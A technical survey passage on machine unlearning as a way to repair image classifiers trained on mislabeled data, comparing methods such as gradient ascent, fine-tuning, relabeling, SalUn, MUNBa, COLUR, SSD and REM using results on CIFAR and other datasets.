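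Di and colleagues deal with the small gradients by exaggerating the label. Ordinary label smoothing replaces $y$ with $(1 - a)\,y + a/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $a$ is a small positive number, which lowers the target for the labeled class slightly below 1. Di and colleagues use a negative $a$, which raises that target above 1. For $a = -0.1$, the targets are (−0.03, 1.07, −0.03), and ascent pushes the dog score down about four times as hard as before.

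Plain gradient ascent can severely reduce a model's accuracy on data it was not meant to forget. Wu and colleagues used it to make a ResNet-18 forget 5,000 random CIFAR-10 pictures, all correctly labeled. Over nine runs, accuracy fell to an average of 20.0% on the forgotten pictures and 20.4% on the test set. Models retrained without those pictures scored 94.4% on the test set and still classified 94.8% of the forgotten pictures correctly.

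Their analysis also gives a more basic reason to distrust ascent. If the forget set makes up a share $\rho$ of the data and the noisy model is at a minimum of its loss, the retrained model lies at approximately

$$\theta_r \approx \theta_o + \frac{\rho}{1 - \rho}\, H_r^{-1}\, \nabla L_f(\theta_o)$$

where $H_r$ is the Hessian of the retain loss. This is the influence estimate from the previous section, applied to a whole set of examples. Ascent follows the gradient but drops the inverse Hessian, so it moves too far in the directions that the retained examples constrain most tightly. Di and colleagues prove that ascent can end up farther from the retrained model than the noisy model was.

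### Fine-tuning and random relabeling

As an unlearning method, fine-tuning uses only the retain set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \nabla L_r(\theta)$$

The method relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose what it learned from examples it no longer trains on. It does not train the network to reject the label "dog".

Random relabeling gives each example in the forget set a new label, drawn at random from all the classes, and trains on the retain set and the relabeled examples together. If the cat's new label is "frog", $p - y$ is (0.01, 0.98, −0.99), about 57 times as long as with the memorized label, so the method starts to break the association at once. Averaged over all possible draws, the push on the scores is $p - 1/K$, which is zero when the network gives every class the same probability, so relabeling has a natural stopping point that ascent lacks.

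However, relabeling adds symmetric noise. With ten classes, about a tenth of the random labels are correct and another tenth repeat the original wrong label. The noise probably does little harm over a few epochs, since networks usually memorize random labels late in training, but it should matter more when the forget set is much larger than the retain set.

### SalUn

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, restrict which weights an unlearning method may change. They compute the gradient of the loss on the forget set at the original model, and treat the weights with the largest entries as salient, meaning that they matter most for the forget set. If $m$ is a list with a 1 for each salient weight and a 0 for each of the others, and $\Delta$ is the change that some unlearning method would make, then

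$$\theta_u = \theta_o + m \odot \Delta$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The remaining weights stay as they were, which should protect what the network knows about other examples.

Santana and Cordeiro describe SalUn as gradient ascent on the forget set for the salient weights and descent on the retain set for the others, which does not match the original paper. Fan and colleagues present the mask as an aid to several unlearning methods and name random labeling as a simple one that it improves. They list gradient ascent among the methods with unstable results.

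Santana and Cordeiro's SalUn results also look more like masked relabeling, meaning relabeling with some of the weights frozen. In 14 of 15 synthetic settings, their SalUn scores are within 0.6 points of their random relabeling scores. They ran SalUn at a step size of 0.013, 130 times the rate they chose to keep plain ascent from diverging, and elsewhere in the paper they class SalUn as a relabeling method.

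### MUNBa

Many unlearning methods combine gradient ascent on the forget set with gradient descent on the retain set. Let $g_r = \nabla L_r$ and $g_f = -\nabla L_f$, so that a step against $g_r$ lowers the retain loss and a step against $g_f$ raises the forget loss. The simplest way to combine these gradients is a weighted sum. Wu and Harandi (2024), in *MUNBa*, found that on CIFAR-10 the two often point in partly opposite directions, and that one is often much longer and dominates the sum.

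MUNBa borrows a rule from the theory of bargaining. Among all steps $d$ of limited length, it chooses the one that maximizes

$$\log(g_r \cdot d) + \log(g_f \cdot d)$$

Each product measures how much the step helps with one of the two aims. The logarithm falls toward minus infinity as its product approaches zero, so a step that sacrifices one aim to the other scores very badly. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the solution simplifies to

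$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \cos\varphi}} \left( \frac{g_r}{\lVert g_r \rVert} + \frac{g_f}{\lVert g_f \rVert} \right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the angle between the gradients. MUNBa scales both gradients to the same length, adds them and subtracts $\eta d$ from the weights.

Suppose $g_r$ has length 1, $g_f$ has length 10 and the cosine of the angle between them is −0.5. The dot product of their plain sum with $g_r$ is 1 − 5 = −4, so the step would raise the loss on the retain set. With MUNBa, the dot products are 0.71 for the retain set and 7.1 for the forget set, so the step improves both objectives. Wu and Harandi prove that neither objective gets worse if the losses are smooth and the steps are small enough. When the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, no step can improve both objectives, so Wu and Harandi add a little noise to the gradients.

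The scaling helps with memorized labels because it amplifies a forget gradient that would otherwise be too small to have much effect. But $d$ always has length $\sqrt{2}$, so the steps do not shrink when the gradients do, and the developer has to decide when to stop.

### Swapping one label for another

If the correct label is known as well, a developer can try to replace the wrong one directly. Warnecke, Pirch and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels*, do this with a single formula. Let $z$ be an example with its wrong label and $\tilde z$ the same example with the correct one. Their first-order update is

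$$\Delta = -\tau \left( \sum \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta_o) - \sum \nabla \ell(z, \theta_o) \right)$$

where the sums run over the examples to be corrected and $\tau$ sets the size of the change. At the raw scores, the difference between the two gradients is $(p - \tilde y) - (p - y) = y - \tilde y$. The prediction cancels out. For the cat picture, the update pushes the dog score down and the cat score up by equal amounts, however firmly the network has memorized "dog". Vanishing gradients, which hold back ascent, are therefore not a problem here.

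The developer has to find a suitable $\tau$ by trial. The second-order update replaces it with the inverse Hessian of the total loss:

$$\Delta = -H^{-1} \left( \sum \nabla \ell(\tilde z, \theta_o) - \sum \nabla \ell(z, \theta_o) \right)$$

In the earlier model that predicts the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, suppose the 10 should have been a 2. The gradient is 4 − 2 = 2 for the correct label and 4 − 10 = −6 for the wrong one, a difference of 8. The Hessian of the summed loss is 4, so the prediction changes by −8/4 = −2, from 4 to 2, which is exactly the mean of the corrected numbers. A deep network's loss isn't quadratic, so the formula is only a local approximation for it and should get worse as the number of corrections grows.

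Warnecke and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a convolutional network of 1.8 million weights, which reached 87% accuracy when trained on clean labels. They swapped labels between pairs of classes, such as cat and truck, which lowered accuracy by about 10% on average. Both updates came close to the original accuracy when 2,500 labels were wrong. With 10,000 wrong labels, a fifth of the training set, neither update was sufficient.

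One epoch of fine-tuning on the corrected data gave similar results. Fine-tuning and the first-order update each took about 10 seconds, the second-order update 20.8 seconds, and retraining more than 15 minutes. The formula therefore had no clear advantage over fine-tuning in this test. However, the first-order version needs only the examples being corrected, which helps when the rest of the data is no longer available. Warnecke and colleagues changed only the fully connected layers at the end of the network, which may have limited what the updates could repair.

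### Five methods compared on four kinds of noise

Santana and Cordeiro ran the most direct comparison of these methods, but left out the label swap. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 with artificial label noise for 200 epochs, then applied each unlearning method for 10 epochs, using exactly the mislabeled examples as the forget set. They ran each experiment with three random seeds and used the same settings for every kind of noise. The step size was 0.0001 for gradient ascent and 0.013 for the other methods.

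The forget sets were large, from 20% to 80% of the data. Their size matters because Fan and colleagues found that an unlearning method's performance when forgetting 10% of CIFAR-10 did not necessarily carry over to forgetting 50%.

The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over the three seeds.

| Dataset and noise | Fine-tuning | Random relabeling | SalUn |
|---|---|---|---|
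| CIFAR-10, symmetric 20% | 92.05 ± 0.18 | 92.33 ± 0.16 | 92.41 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 50% | 87.93 ± 0.42 | 88.97 ± 0.47 | 88.96 ± 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, symmetric 80% | 76.79 ± 0.89 | 76.07 ± 1.12 | 76.19 ± 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10, asymmetric 40% | 92.79 ± 0.25 | 92.39 ± 0.37 | 92.58 ± 0.30 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 20% | 91.84 ± 0.21 | 92.28 ± 0.12 | 92.44 ± 0.14 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 30% | 91.07 ± 0.12 | 91.64 ± 0.31 | 91.52 ± 0.31 |
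| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 40% | 91.71 ± 1.64 | 91.99 ± 0.32 | 92.16 ± 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, instance-dependent 50% | 88.11 ± 0.73 | 89.28 ± 1.00 | 89.26 ± 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 20% | 67.02 ± 0.38 | 68.32 ± 0.42 | 68.08 ± 0.29 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 50% | 61.64 ± 0.51 | 62.57 ± 0.18 | 62.25 ± 0.16 |
| CIFAR-100, symmetric 80% | 36.48 ± 1.17 | 32.09 ± 1.35 | 30.70 ± 1.46 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 20% | 65.46 ± 3.06 | 67.55 ± 1.74 | 67.79 ± 0.79 |
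| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 30% | 61.43 ± 1.36 | 65.08 ± 1.20 | 64.70 ± 0.11 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 40% | 62.29 ± 3.12 | 64.72 ± 0.80 | 64.95 ± 0.28 |
| CIFAR-100, instance-dependent 50% | 62.62 ± 1.28 | 63.92 ± 2.22 | 63.37 ± 1.79 |

**Asymmetric noise.** The noisy model scored 89.36% and the retrained model 93.27%. Fine-tuning reached 92.79%, a recovery rate of 88%. All the methods except gradient ascent finished within about a point of retraining, including MUNBa at 92.19%. Gradient ascent reached 89.53%, a recovery rate of 4%. Its tiny step size kept the network intact but left most of the damage from the noisy labels in place.

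**Symmetric noise.** On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning, relabeling and SalUn scored nearly the same at 20% noise, and relabeling and SalUn led by about a point at 50%. At 80%, MUNBa scored 79.73%, three points above fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, MUNBa and fine-tuning were within one standard deviation of each other, while relabeling and SalUn were more than four points behind fine-tuning. They probably fell behind because, at this noise rate, the examples with new random labels outnumber the clean ones by about four to one.

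MUNBa's lead at 80% noise may come partly from extra training. Ten epochs of fine-tuning in batches of 256 take about 1,560 updates at 20% noise, where 40,000 pictures are retained, but only about 390 at 80% noise, where 10,000 are retained. The running time of fine-tuning fell accordingly, from 1.15 minutes to 0.25 minutes. Comparing the methods at equal numbers of updates would show how much of the lead comes from the bargaining rule.

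With instance-dependent noise, relabeling beat fine-tuning at every noise rate, by 0.3 to 1.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1.3 to 3.7 points on CIFAR-100, though some of these differences are small relative to the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, relabeling and SalUn did as well as retraining, which averaged 91.76%, while the noisy model averaged 87.53%. On CIFAR-100 at 50% noise, relabeling came within about three points of retraining and took 1.15 minutes instead of 15.10.

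Santana and Cordeiro suggest that relabeling is better at removing systematic mistakes that have become part of what the network learned. Their other results don't fit this well, because relabeling also led under symmetric noise at 20% and 50%, where the mistakes are random, and trailed slightly under asymmetric noise, which is the most systematic kind. Relabeling may instead help because it keeps the forget set in use and so trains on more pictures.

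Santana and Cordeiro trained a ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on Food-101N, which has real-world label noise, and took the forget set from the examples marked as noisy in the dataset. They ran each method only once.

| Model | Test accuracy (%) | Time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy model | 71.30 | 703 |
| Retrained model | 74.19 | 422 |
| Gradient ascent | 71.19 | 9 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.84 | 36 |
| Random relabeling | 73.10 | 41 |
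| SalUn | 72.86 | 45 |
| MUNBa | 72.75 | 91 |

Random relabeling closed 62% of the gap to retraining in about a tenth of the time. The four methods that improved on the noisy model are within 0.35 points of each other, too close to rank from single runs. Gradient ascent scored slightly below the noisy model, although Santana and Cordeiro write that all the unlearning methods substantially outperform it.

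These results do not hold for open-set noise, where even retraining lowered accuracy. All the experiments used the same small architecture, so the savings for large models are an extrapolation.

### Why plain fine-tuning does so well

Fine-tuning works because it keeps changing the weights, even though the network already fits most of the correct labels closely after 200 epochs. The fine-tuning step size of 0.013 is not much below the 0.02 of the original training, and random cropping and flipping keep altering the pictures. As the weights change, training on other cat pictures restores whatever the network needs to recognize cats in general, but no example restores the adjustment that made the network label one particular cat a dog.

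The same reasoning may explain why fine-tuning did best under asymmetric noise. If a network has learned to confuse two similar classes, training on correctly labeled pictures of those classes directly counters the confusion. Correcting a shared pattern should take fewer updates than undoing thousands of separate exceptions. No one has isolated this mechanism in these experiments, but it is consistent with the earlier evidence that networks keep much of what they learned from clean data.

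However, good test accuracy does not mean a network has forgotten the wrong labels. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuned networks still gave the original label to 99.7% of the pictures they were supposed to forget, about five percentage points more than retrained networks did.

Warnecke and colleagues found a clearer case in a small language model they trained on *Alice in Wonderland* with an added sentence containing a telephone number. Fine-tuning kept the model's accuracy high, but an attacker could still extract the number. For 15-digit numbers, a measure of how readily the model produces the sequence averaged 109 before fine-tuning and 50 after, with wide variation between runs. Both closed-form updates reduced this measure to nearly zero.

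Such traces matter less when the goal is to correct a network than when it is to protect privacy. Santana and Cordeiro did not count how many wrong labels each repaired network still predicted, so their ranking does not show how thoroughly each method removes the influence of those labels.

### Forgetting only part of the noise

Santana and Cordeiro also varied how many of the mislabeled examples the forget set contained, from 25% to 100%. They tested fine-tuning, SalUn and MUNBa on both CIFAR datasets with 20%, 50% and 80% symmetric noise. Accuracy rose steadily as the forget set included more of the mislabeled examples, and even partial forgetting gave substantially higher accuracy than the noisy model.

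If half of 50,000 labels are wrong and the developer finds half of those, a third of the 37,500 retained pictures are still mislabeled, and all three methods keep training on them. The test did not cover the opposite error, in which correctly labeled pictures end up in the forget set.

An early attempt to combine detection and unlearning ran into the same difficulty. In *ミスラベルデータの忘却による学習済みモデルの汎化性能の向上手法の提案* (a proposal for improving trained models by forgetting mislabeled data), Sugiura, Okamura and colleagues used the trained model to compute an anomaly score for each MNIST example, then unlearned the examples they flagged. Unlearning the mislabeled examples improved accuracy on new data when they tested that step on its own. But detection got worse as the share of wrong labels grew, and this held back the combined method. The group's later journal paper, *Removing Mislabeled Data from Trained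 Models via Machine Unlearning* (Sugiura, Okamura and Yanai, 2025), was motivated by the growing cost of retraining.

### COLUR: alternating unlearning and relearning

Unlearning a wrong label doesn't teach the network the right one, so COLUR, the method of Sui and colleagues, alternates between unlearning wrong labels and learning right ones. It applies to a working model that deteriorated when its developers continued training it on noisy data. The method needs a copy of the model from before that training to serve as the "teacher" for the damaged model, the "student".

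1. Both models predict a class for every new picture. Where they disagree, COLUR multiplies their confidences and takes the square root. If the teacher predicts "cat" with 0.90 and the student "dog" with 0.98, the result is 0.94. Pictures above a threshold form the forget set.
2. The student unlearns its own predictions on these pictures by gradient ascent with smoothed labels.
3. Both models then relearn. They train on blends of low-confidence pictures with pictures on which they confidently agree, using blended predictions as labels. They also train on the agreed pictures alone, with smoothed labels.

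The unlearning step follows Di and colleagues, except that their theory calls for a negative smoothing rate, whereas Sui and colleagues define the rate as lying between 0 and 1. Taken literally, this definition can make unlearning reinforce the wrong label. With a rate of 0.1, the smoothed label for the cat picture assigns 0.93 to "dog". The network's prediction of 0.98 is already above that, so ascent would push the dog score even higher.

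Sui and colleagues tested COLUR with two families of convolutional networks, EfficientNet and WideResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Flower-102 (102 kinds of flowers) and Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds of cats and dogs). COLUR had the highest accuracy in 15 of 16 settings when compared with nine methods designed for training with noisy labels. The exception was Flower-102 with a quarter of the labels wrong, where COLUR scored 90.4% and another method scored 90.7%. When nine tenths of the new labels on CIFAR-10 were wrong, COLUR raised accuracy from 30.0% to 80.3%.

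They also compared COLUR with unlearning methods that received the exact list of wrong labels. On CIFAR-10, training on new data with half the labels wrong had reduced accuracy from 84.9% to 65.1%. Gradient ascent raised it to 69.8%, SalUn to 79.4% and COLUR to 87.3%. On Flower-102, SalUn slightly lowered accuracy, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The comparison did not include fine-tuning on the correct labels or retraining, so it does not show whether COLUR is better than the simplest alternatives.

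Most of COLUR's benefit seems to come from relearning. Sui and colleagues switched its parts on and off with half the labels wrong, using symmetric noise for the flowers and asymmetric noise for the pets:

| Parts in use | Flower-102 (%) | Oxford-IIIT Pet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (noisy model) | 66.47 | 53.69 |
| Unlearning only | 67.25 | 69.15 |
| Relearning only | 87.55 | 90.13 |
| Unlearning and relearning | 90.49 | 91.17 |

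Adding unlearning to relearning gained 2.9 points on the flowers and 1.0 on the pets. If these gains hold up across repeated runs, unlearning does contribute, but much less than relearning alone, which gained 21 and 36 points.

### Altering the training pictures

Influence functions suggest another way to unlearn, which is to change the data that the network trains on. Let $v = H^{-1}\nabla L_f(\theta_o)$ be the direction in which the influence estimate says the weights should move. Wu and colleagues altered each picture $x$ in the direction

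$$\delta_x = \nabla_x \left\langle \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_o; x, y),\, -v \right\rangle$$

so that an ordinary training step on the altered picture would move the weights more nearly along $v$. The technique comes from an earlier method for improving supervised training.

The public code for that method had two errors. It computed the changes on cropped, flipped and rescaled images but applied them to the originals, so the changes could land on the wrong pixels. It was also meant to adjust the labels, but the adjustments were too small to change them at the computer's numerical precision. Wu and colleagues fixed the first error and tested three possible uses on CIFAR-10, with three pairs of random seeds.

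The method did not work as a way of forgetting on its own. In the most closely examined run, the best version had a test accuracy of 94.5% but still correctly classified all the pictures it was meant to forget, against 94.6% for the retrained model. Across several measures, it differed from the retrained model by an average of 4.4 points, compared with 1.7 for SalUn.

They also used the altered pictures to preserve accuracy while using a different method for the forgetting, which met their criteria in one of three runs. They then tried the technique as a starting point for a method that unlearns with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered to make the network misclassify them. The technique never beat both of the simpler starting points, and computing the directions added 47 to 66 seconds.

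All the forgotten pictures had correct labels, so the experiments do not rule out better results on mislabeled ones. The target would be different with label noise, because a network retrained without the forgotten pictures should recognize correctly labeled ones about as well as new pictures but should rarely reproduce a wrong label it never saw.

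## Unlearning when only some of the mislabeled examples are known

Developers rarely find every wrong label in a large dataset. A team that carefully checks a random tenth of the pictures will find about a tenth of the wrong labels, and the rest will stay in the retain set. Goel and colleagues ask whether a developer can use the forget set to undo the harm done by all the bad data. They assume that the forget set is a random sample of the bad data and contains no clean examples. The discovery rate is the share of the bad data that the developer has found. A good method needs only a low discovery rate to bring accuracy on the affected classes to, say, 90% of what retraining without any of the bad data would achieve.

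### The interclass confusion test

In this test, Goel and colleagues choose two classes and give half the training pictures of each the other class's label. On CIFAR-10, they swap labels between cats and dogs, which mislabels 5,000 pictures, a tenth of the dataset. On CIFAR-100, where each class has only 500 training pictures, they swap labels between maples and oaks, which mislabels 500 pictures, or 1%. The resulting networks also confuse the two classes on new pictures.

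For contrast, they tested backdoor triggers. An attacker adds a small patch of white pixels to some training pictures and labels them all as one class, so the network learns to predict that class whenever the patch appears. In the main experiments, 500 pictures contained the trigger.

Goel and colleagues used ResNet-9, a small image network, for CIFAR-10 and the much larger WideResNet-28x10 for CIFAR-100. They varied the discovery rate from 10% to 100%, with three random seeds, and compared retraining with four cheaper methods:

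- Fine-tuning on the retain set.
- Scrub, which pushes the network's outputs on the forget set away from those of the original network and keeps its outputs on the retain set close to them.
- Bad Teacher, which trains the network to imitate an untrained network on the forget set and the original network on everything else.
- Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks chosen weights without further training.

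When labels were swapped between two classes, retraining steadily improved accuracy on those classes as developers found more of the mislabeled examples. With triggers, retraining made no difference until developers knew at least 80% of the poisoned pictures, even though these were only 1% of the training set, so finding 400 of 500 poisoned pictures can be too few. None of the five methods handled both problems well when 20% or more of the bad data was still unknown.

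Fine-tuning did better than Scrub on swapped labels but worse on triggers. Bad Teacher did poorly on both, because training a network to give random outputs on a mislabeled cat does not help it recognize cats. Fine-tuning took 10.5 minutes on average, and retraining took 49.9 minutes.

### What the leftover labels teach

Suppose 500 of 50,000 labels are wrong, and the developer finds 400 and retrains the network on the other 49,600 examples (the retain set). The effect of the 100 remaining wrong labels depends on which other examples in the retain set contradict them. The table compares three cases on CIFAR-100, assuming that none of the images with triggers actually belonged to the attacker's chosen class.

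| Kind of error | Relevant group | Wrong before the search | Wrong in the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maples and oaks swapped | Maples | 250 of 500 (50%) | 50 of 300 (17%) |
| Backdoor trigger | Pictures with the trigger | 500 of 500 (100%) | 100 of 100 (100%) |
| Random wrong labels | Any one class | about 5 of 500 (1%) | about 1 of 496 (0.2%) |

After the search, 50 maples are still labeled "oak" and 50 oaks are still labeled "maple", and all 100 train the network to confuse the two classes. But correctly labeled maples now outnumber mislabeled ones 250 to 50, whereas before the search the numbers were equal. Each additional swapped label that the developer finds weakens the error a little more, which would explain why retraining improved steadily.

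Every remaining picture with a trigger still has the attacker's label, and hardly any clean picture has the white patch. Deleting 400 examples therefore leaves the association between the patch and the label as consistent as before, and 100 examples are apparently enough for the model to learn it.

Random wrong labels share no pattern. If the developer misses a maple labeled "truck," that label has little effect on how the network classifies other maples, and the next missed error involves some other class. Unlearning each mislabeled example the developer finds removes one separate exception that the network learned, so accuracy should rise steadily with the share found, as it did in Santana and Cordeiro's partial-forgetting test.

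Test accuracy can also miss errors that remain on the training images. When Goel and colleagues swapped only 100 labels on CIFAR-100, they saw no clear effect on new images of maples and oaks, but the unlearned networks still misclassified maples and oaks they had trained on.

### Why retraining stops being the right target

When only some of the mislabeled examples are known, a model retrained without them still learns from the rest. An unlearning method that imitated this model perfectly would reproduce its mistakes, even if it used less computation than retraining.

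Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, give the two aims separate names. Untraining removes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, and its target is the usual retrained model, $A(D \setminus D_f)$. They reserve the word unlearning for removing the whole behavior that those examples represent. If $D_c$ contains all the training examples of that behavior, the target becomes

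$$A(D \setminus D_c)$$

The two targets are the same when $D_f = D_c$. Otherwise, the method has to generalize from the examples it was given to the remaining mislabeled ones, much as ordinary learning does.

Unlearning from a partial forget set can be hard because the known examples do not fully determine the behavior to remove. Twenty cat pictures labeled "dog" might come from an annotator who swapped the two classes, one who called every small animal a dog, or one who struggled only with dark photographs. Goel and colleagues suggest using the known bad examples to find more, but they cite learning theory results implying that this may be impossible when the known set is small and the errors are hard to detect. In their main trigger experiments on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, developers know at most 500 bad pictures, each described by 3,072 numbers.

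Random label errors produce no common behavior that a developer could infer from the known examples, so knowing that one cat is labeled "truck" does not help identify a mislabeled frog. The developer has to detect the remaining errors individually, for instance by their loss or self-influence, or make it harder for the network to memorize exceptions.

Finding only some of the mislabeled examples also makes an unlearning method harder to tune. Maples and oaks make up only 2% of the CIFAR-100 test set, so a network can still confuse them and have excellent overall accuracy. The developer also may not know the correct labels of the forget set, and so can't directly measure whether the network's predictions have been corrected. Goel and colleagues used a score that gave equal weight to accuracy on validation data and the share of the forget set on which the network had changed its prediction.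 This score rises with any change, even from one wrong class to another.

The number of classes matters here too. When Goel and colleagues inserted triggers into PCam, a set of medical images with two classes (with or without tumor tissue), Scrub did well even at low discovery rates. With only two classes, moving the model away from the wrong label moves it toward the right one.

### Selective Synaptic Dampening

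*Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduces SSD, a method that shrinks the weights that matter much more to the forget set than to the training data as a whole. SSD does not train on the retain set, so the network does not relearn from the mislabeled examples that remain there.

It measures how much a weight matters with the diagonal of the Fisher information matrix. As *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) writes it out, the importance of weight $\theta_i$ on a dataset $S$ is

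$$F_i(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{(x,y) \in S} \left( \frac{\partial \ell(x, y)}{\partial \theta_i} \right)^2$$

This is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Near a minimum, it approximates how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes, and it requires far less computation than second derivatives.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Compute $F_i(D)$ for every weight on the full training set. The developer can do this once after training, store the result and discard the data.
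2. Compute $F_i(D_f)$ on the forget set.
3. Select each weight for which $F_i(D_f) > \alpha F_i(D)$, where $\alpha$ is a threshold that the developer chooses.
4. Multiply each selected weight by $\beta = \min\left(\lambda F_i(D)/F_i(D_f),\ 1\right)$, where $\lambda$ controls how gentle the change is.

Suppose $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$. A weight that is three times as important to the forget set as to the full data stays the same. One that is 20 times as important shrinks to a twentieth of its value, and one that is 800 times as important shrinks almost to zero. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 would shrink the second weight only to a quarter of its value.

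Foster and colleagues arrived at this rule by starting from pruning. Zeroing every weight with any importance to the forget set would badly damage the network, since most weights matter to both the forget set and the retained data. Pruning only the weights above an importance threshold protects the shared weights, but it treats a weight just above the threshold the same as one far above it, a sharp division that gradual shrinking removes.

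Using the full data in the denominator saves computation, but it limits the ratio $F_i(D_f)/F_i(D)$ when the forget set is large. If the forget set makes up a share $\rho$ of the data, then $F_i(D)$ is at least $\rho F_i(D_f)$, so the ratio cannot exceed $1/\rho$. With 20% of the data in the forget set, no ratio exceeds 5, and a threshold of 10 selects nothing. Foster and colleagues justify the shortcut by assuming a small forget set, which fits deletion requests better than heavy label noise. Using the retain set in the denominator instead removes this limit.

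SSD removes backdoor triggers well. In experiments by Goel and colleagues, knowing 10% of the poisoned pictures was enough to restore accuracy on pictures with the trigger, and the method took 1.8 minutes on average. However, it considerably reduced accuracy on pictures without the trigger, by 8.9 points from 90.5% on CIFAR-10 and by 3.3 points from 73.8% on CIFAR-100.

It failed on swapped labels. None of the settings that Goel and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10 improved accuracy on the cat and dog classes at any discovery rate, and average accuracy on the other classes fell by 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.4 points on CIFAR-100.

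Goel and colleagues suspected that a network stores a trigger in a few weights but spreads a confusion between two classes over many. They found that a few weights had importance ratios as high as 800 for triggers, while no ratio reached 200 for swapped labels. This fits their explanation, although the ratios alone do not show what the extreme weights do. If the explanation is right, SSD has no suitable weights to shrink for swapped labels. Random label noise should be harder still, because the network has to store thousands of unrelated exceptions.

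### How regular the errors are

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) classifies these problems by discovery rate and by regularity, meaning how much the bad examples resemble one another. Regularity is low for random wrong labels, medium for swaps between two classes and high for backdoor triggers.

One way to measure regularity is to hold out a bad example, train the network on others, and check how often it predicts the held-out example's bad label. A network trained on other pictures with the trigger will predict the attacker's class for a new one, but training on other random errors doesn't help it predict that a particular cat is labeled "truck".

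Schoepf and colleagues found that earlier methods each worked in only some of these settings. Mislabeled examples left in the training data harm retraining and fine-tuning, and the harm is greater and more sudden when the errors are regular. They also tested Potion, a successor to SSD that shrinks more and more weights until the network stops predicting the wrong labels for the forget set. Potion removed triggers well, but on less regular errors it had to change so many weights that it damaged the network beyond repair.

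### Redirection for Erasing Memory

If a developer has found only half of the swapped cats and dogs, for example, training on the retain set will still teach the network some of the remaining errors. REM allows this, but it is designed to make the network store those errors in extra neurons, which REM then removes.

1. **Expand.** REM adds new channels with random weights to each convolutional layer.
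2. **Remove.** It makes the original part of the network unlearn the known wrong labels, without using the retain set, until the network gives fewer than 20% of the forget set their wrong labels. This also damages the network's other predictions.
3. **Repair and redirect.** It trains the expanded network on all the data, including the known wrong labels. Every example passes through the whole original part, but through only a fifth of the new neurons. All the known bad examples share the same fifth, and every other example gets its own random selection. Throughout this step, REM keeps pushing the original part away from the known wrong labels.
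4. **Drop.** It deletes the new neurons and keeps the repaired original part.

For the removal, REM uses negative preference optimization (NPO), a method developed for language models. Let $p$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label and $p_0$ its value at the start. In its simplest form, the method minimizes

$$2 \ln\left(1 + \frac{p}{p_0}\right)$$

Gradient ascent lowers $\ln p$, which has no lower limit. This expression stops at zero. Its push on the weights is $2p/(p + p_0)$ times that of gradient ascent, so both methods start out equally strong. By the time the dog probability for a mislabeled cat has fallen from 0.98 to 0.01, the push is only about 2% as strong. (The published REM formula has cross-entropy losses in place of these probabilities. Taken literally, that would reverse the direction of training.)

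The shared neurons make it easy for the network to store an error common to many examples. Training constantly pushes the original part, but not the shared neurons, away from labeling these cats as dogs. In a test with triggers, half of them known, the proportion of poisoned pictures to which the original part gave the attacker's label fell from 99% to about 10%, roughly chance level. The expanded network still gave them that label.

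Undiscovered errors are harder to redirect because they haven't been identified as examples that should use the shared neurons. Two random selections of a fifth of the neurons have only about a fifth of their members in common, so an undiscovered swap has limited access to the shared neurons. An undiscovered random error may be easier to handle because the network can memorize it individually in its own selection of neurons.

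### How well REM works on label noise

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 (2%) of the training images in CIFAR-10 and tested all three kinds of error at ten discovery rates with three seeds. The table gives averages over these settings for a ResNet-9 at half its usual capacity. The middle column shows how often the network predicts the true class of the corrupted training images.

| Method | Corrupted pictures (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
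|---|---|---|
| No repair | 35.3 | 89.9 |
| Scrub | 47.1 | 90.7 |
| Fine-tuning | 49.1 | 90.7 |
| Potion | 49.4 | 53.1 |
| Retraining | 53.6 | 90.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 |
| NPO | 64.8 | 87.6 |
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 |

REM corrects far more of the bad examples than retraining does and has the same test accuracy, but these averages include triggers as well as label noise. For random wrong labels alone, at a discovery rate of 50%, Schoepf and colleagues report that REM averaged 76.6% accuracy on the corrupted pictures and 89.2% on the test set over three seeds. A retrained network that recognized 90% of the discovered pictures and memorized every undiscovered wrong label would score only 45% on the corrupted ones. REM therefore seems to correct many random errors that nobody has identified.

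Part of the success comes from the smaller network, which has less room for memorization. At full capacity, accuracy on the corrupted pictures was 15.2% without repair, 44.1% with retraining, 54.5% with NPO and 65.4% with REM. Retraining and NPO did much worse than in the smaller network, and REM fell well short of the 81.2% that its developers emphasize.

The redirection also contributes less than Schoepf and colleagues suggest when they call it essential. Replacing it with fine-tuning on the retain set, while still pushing against the known wrong labels, lowered accuracy on the corrupted pictures only from 81.2% to 77.3%. Most of REM's advantage over NPO therefore seems to come from repairing the network while the removal continues.

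REM also scored highest on other datasets. With a vision transformer on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, REM scored 84.7% on the corrupted pictures, compared with 80.3% for gradient ascent and 65.3% for retraining. With 100 corrupted pictures in Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, REM scored 76.0% and Scrub 67.6%.

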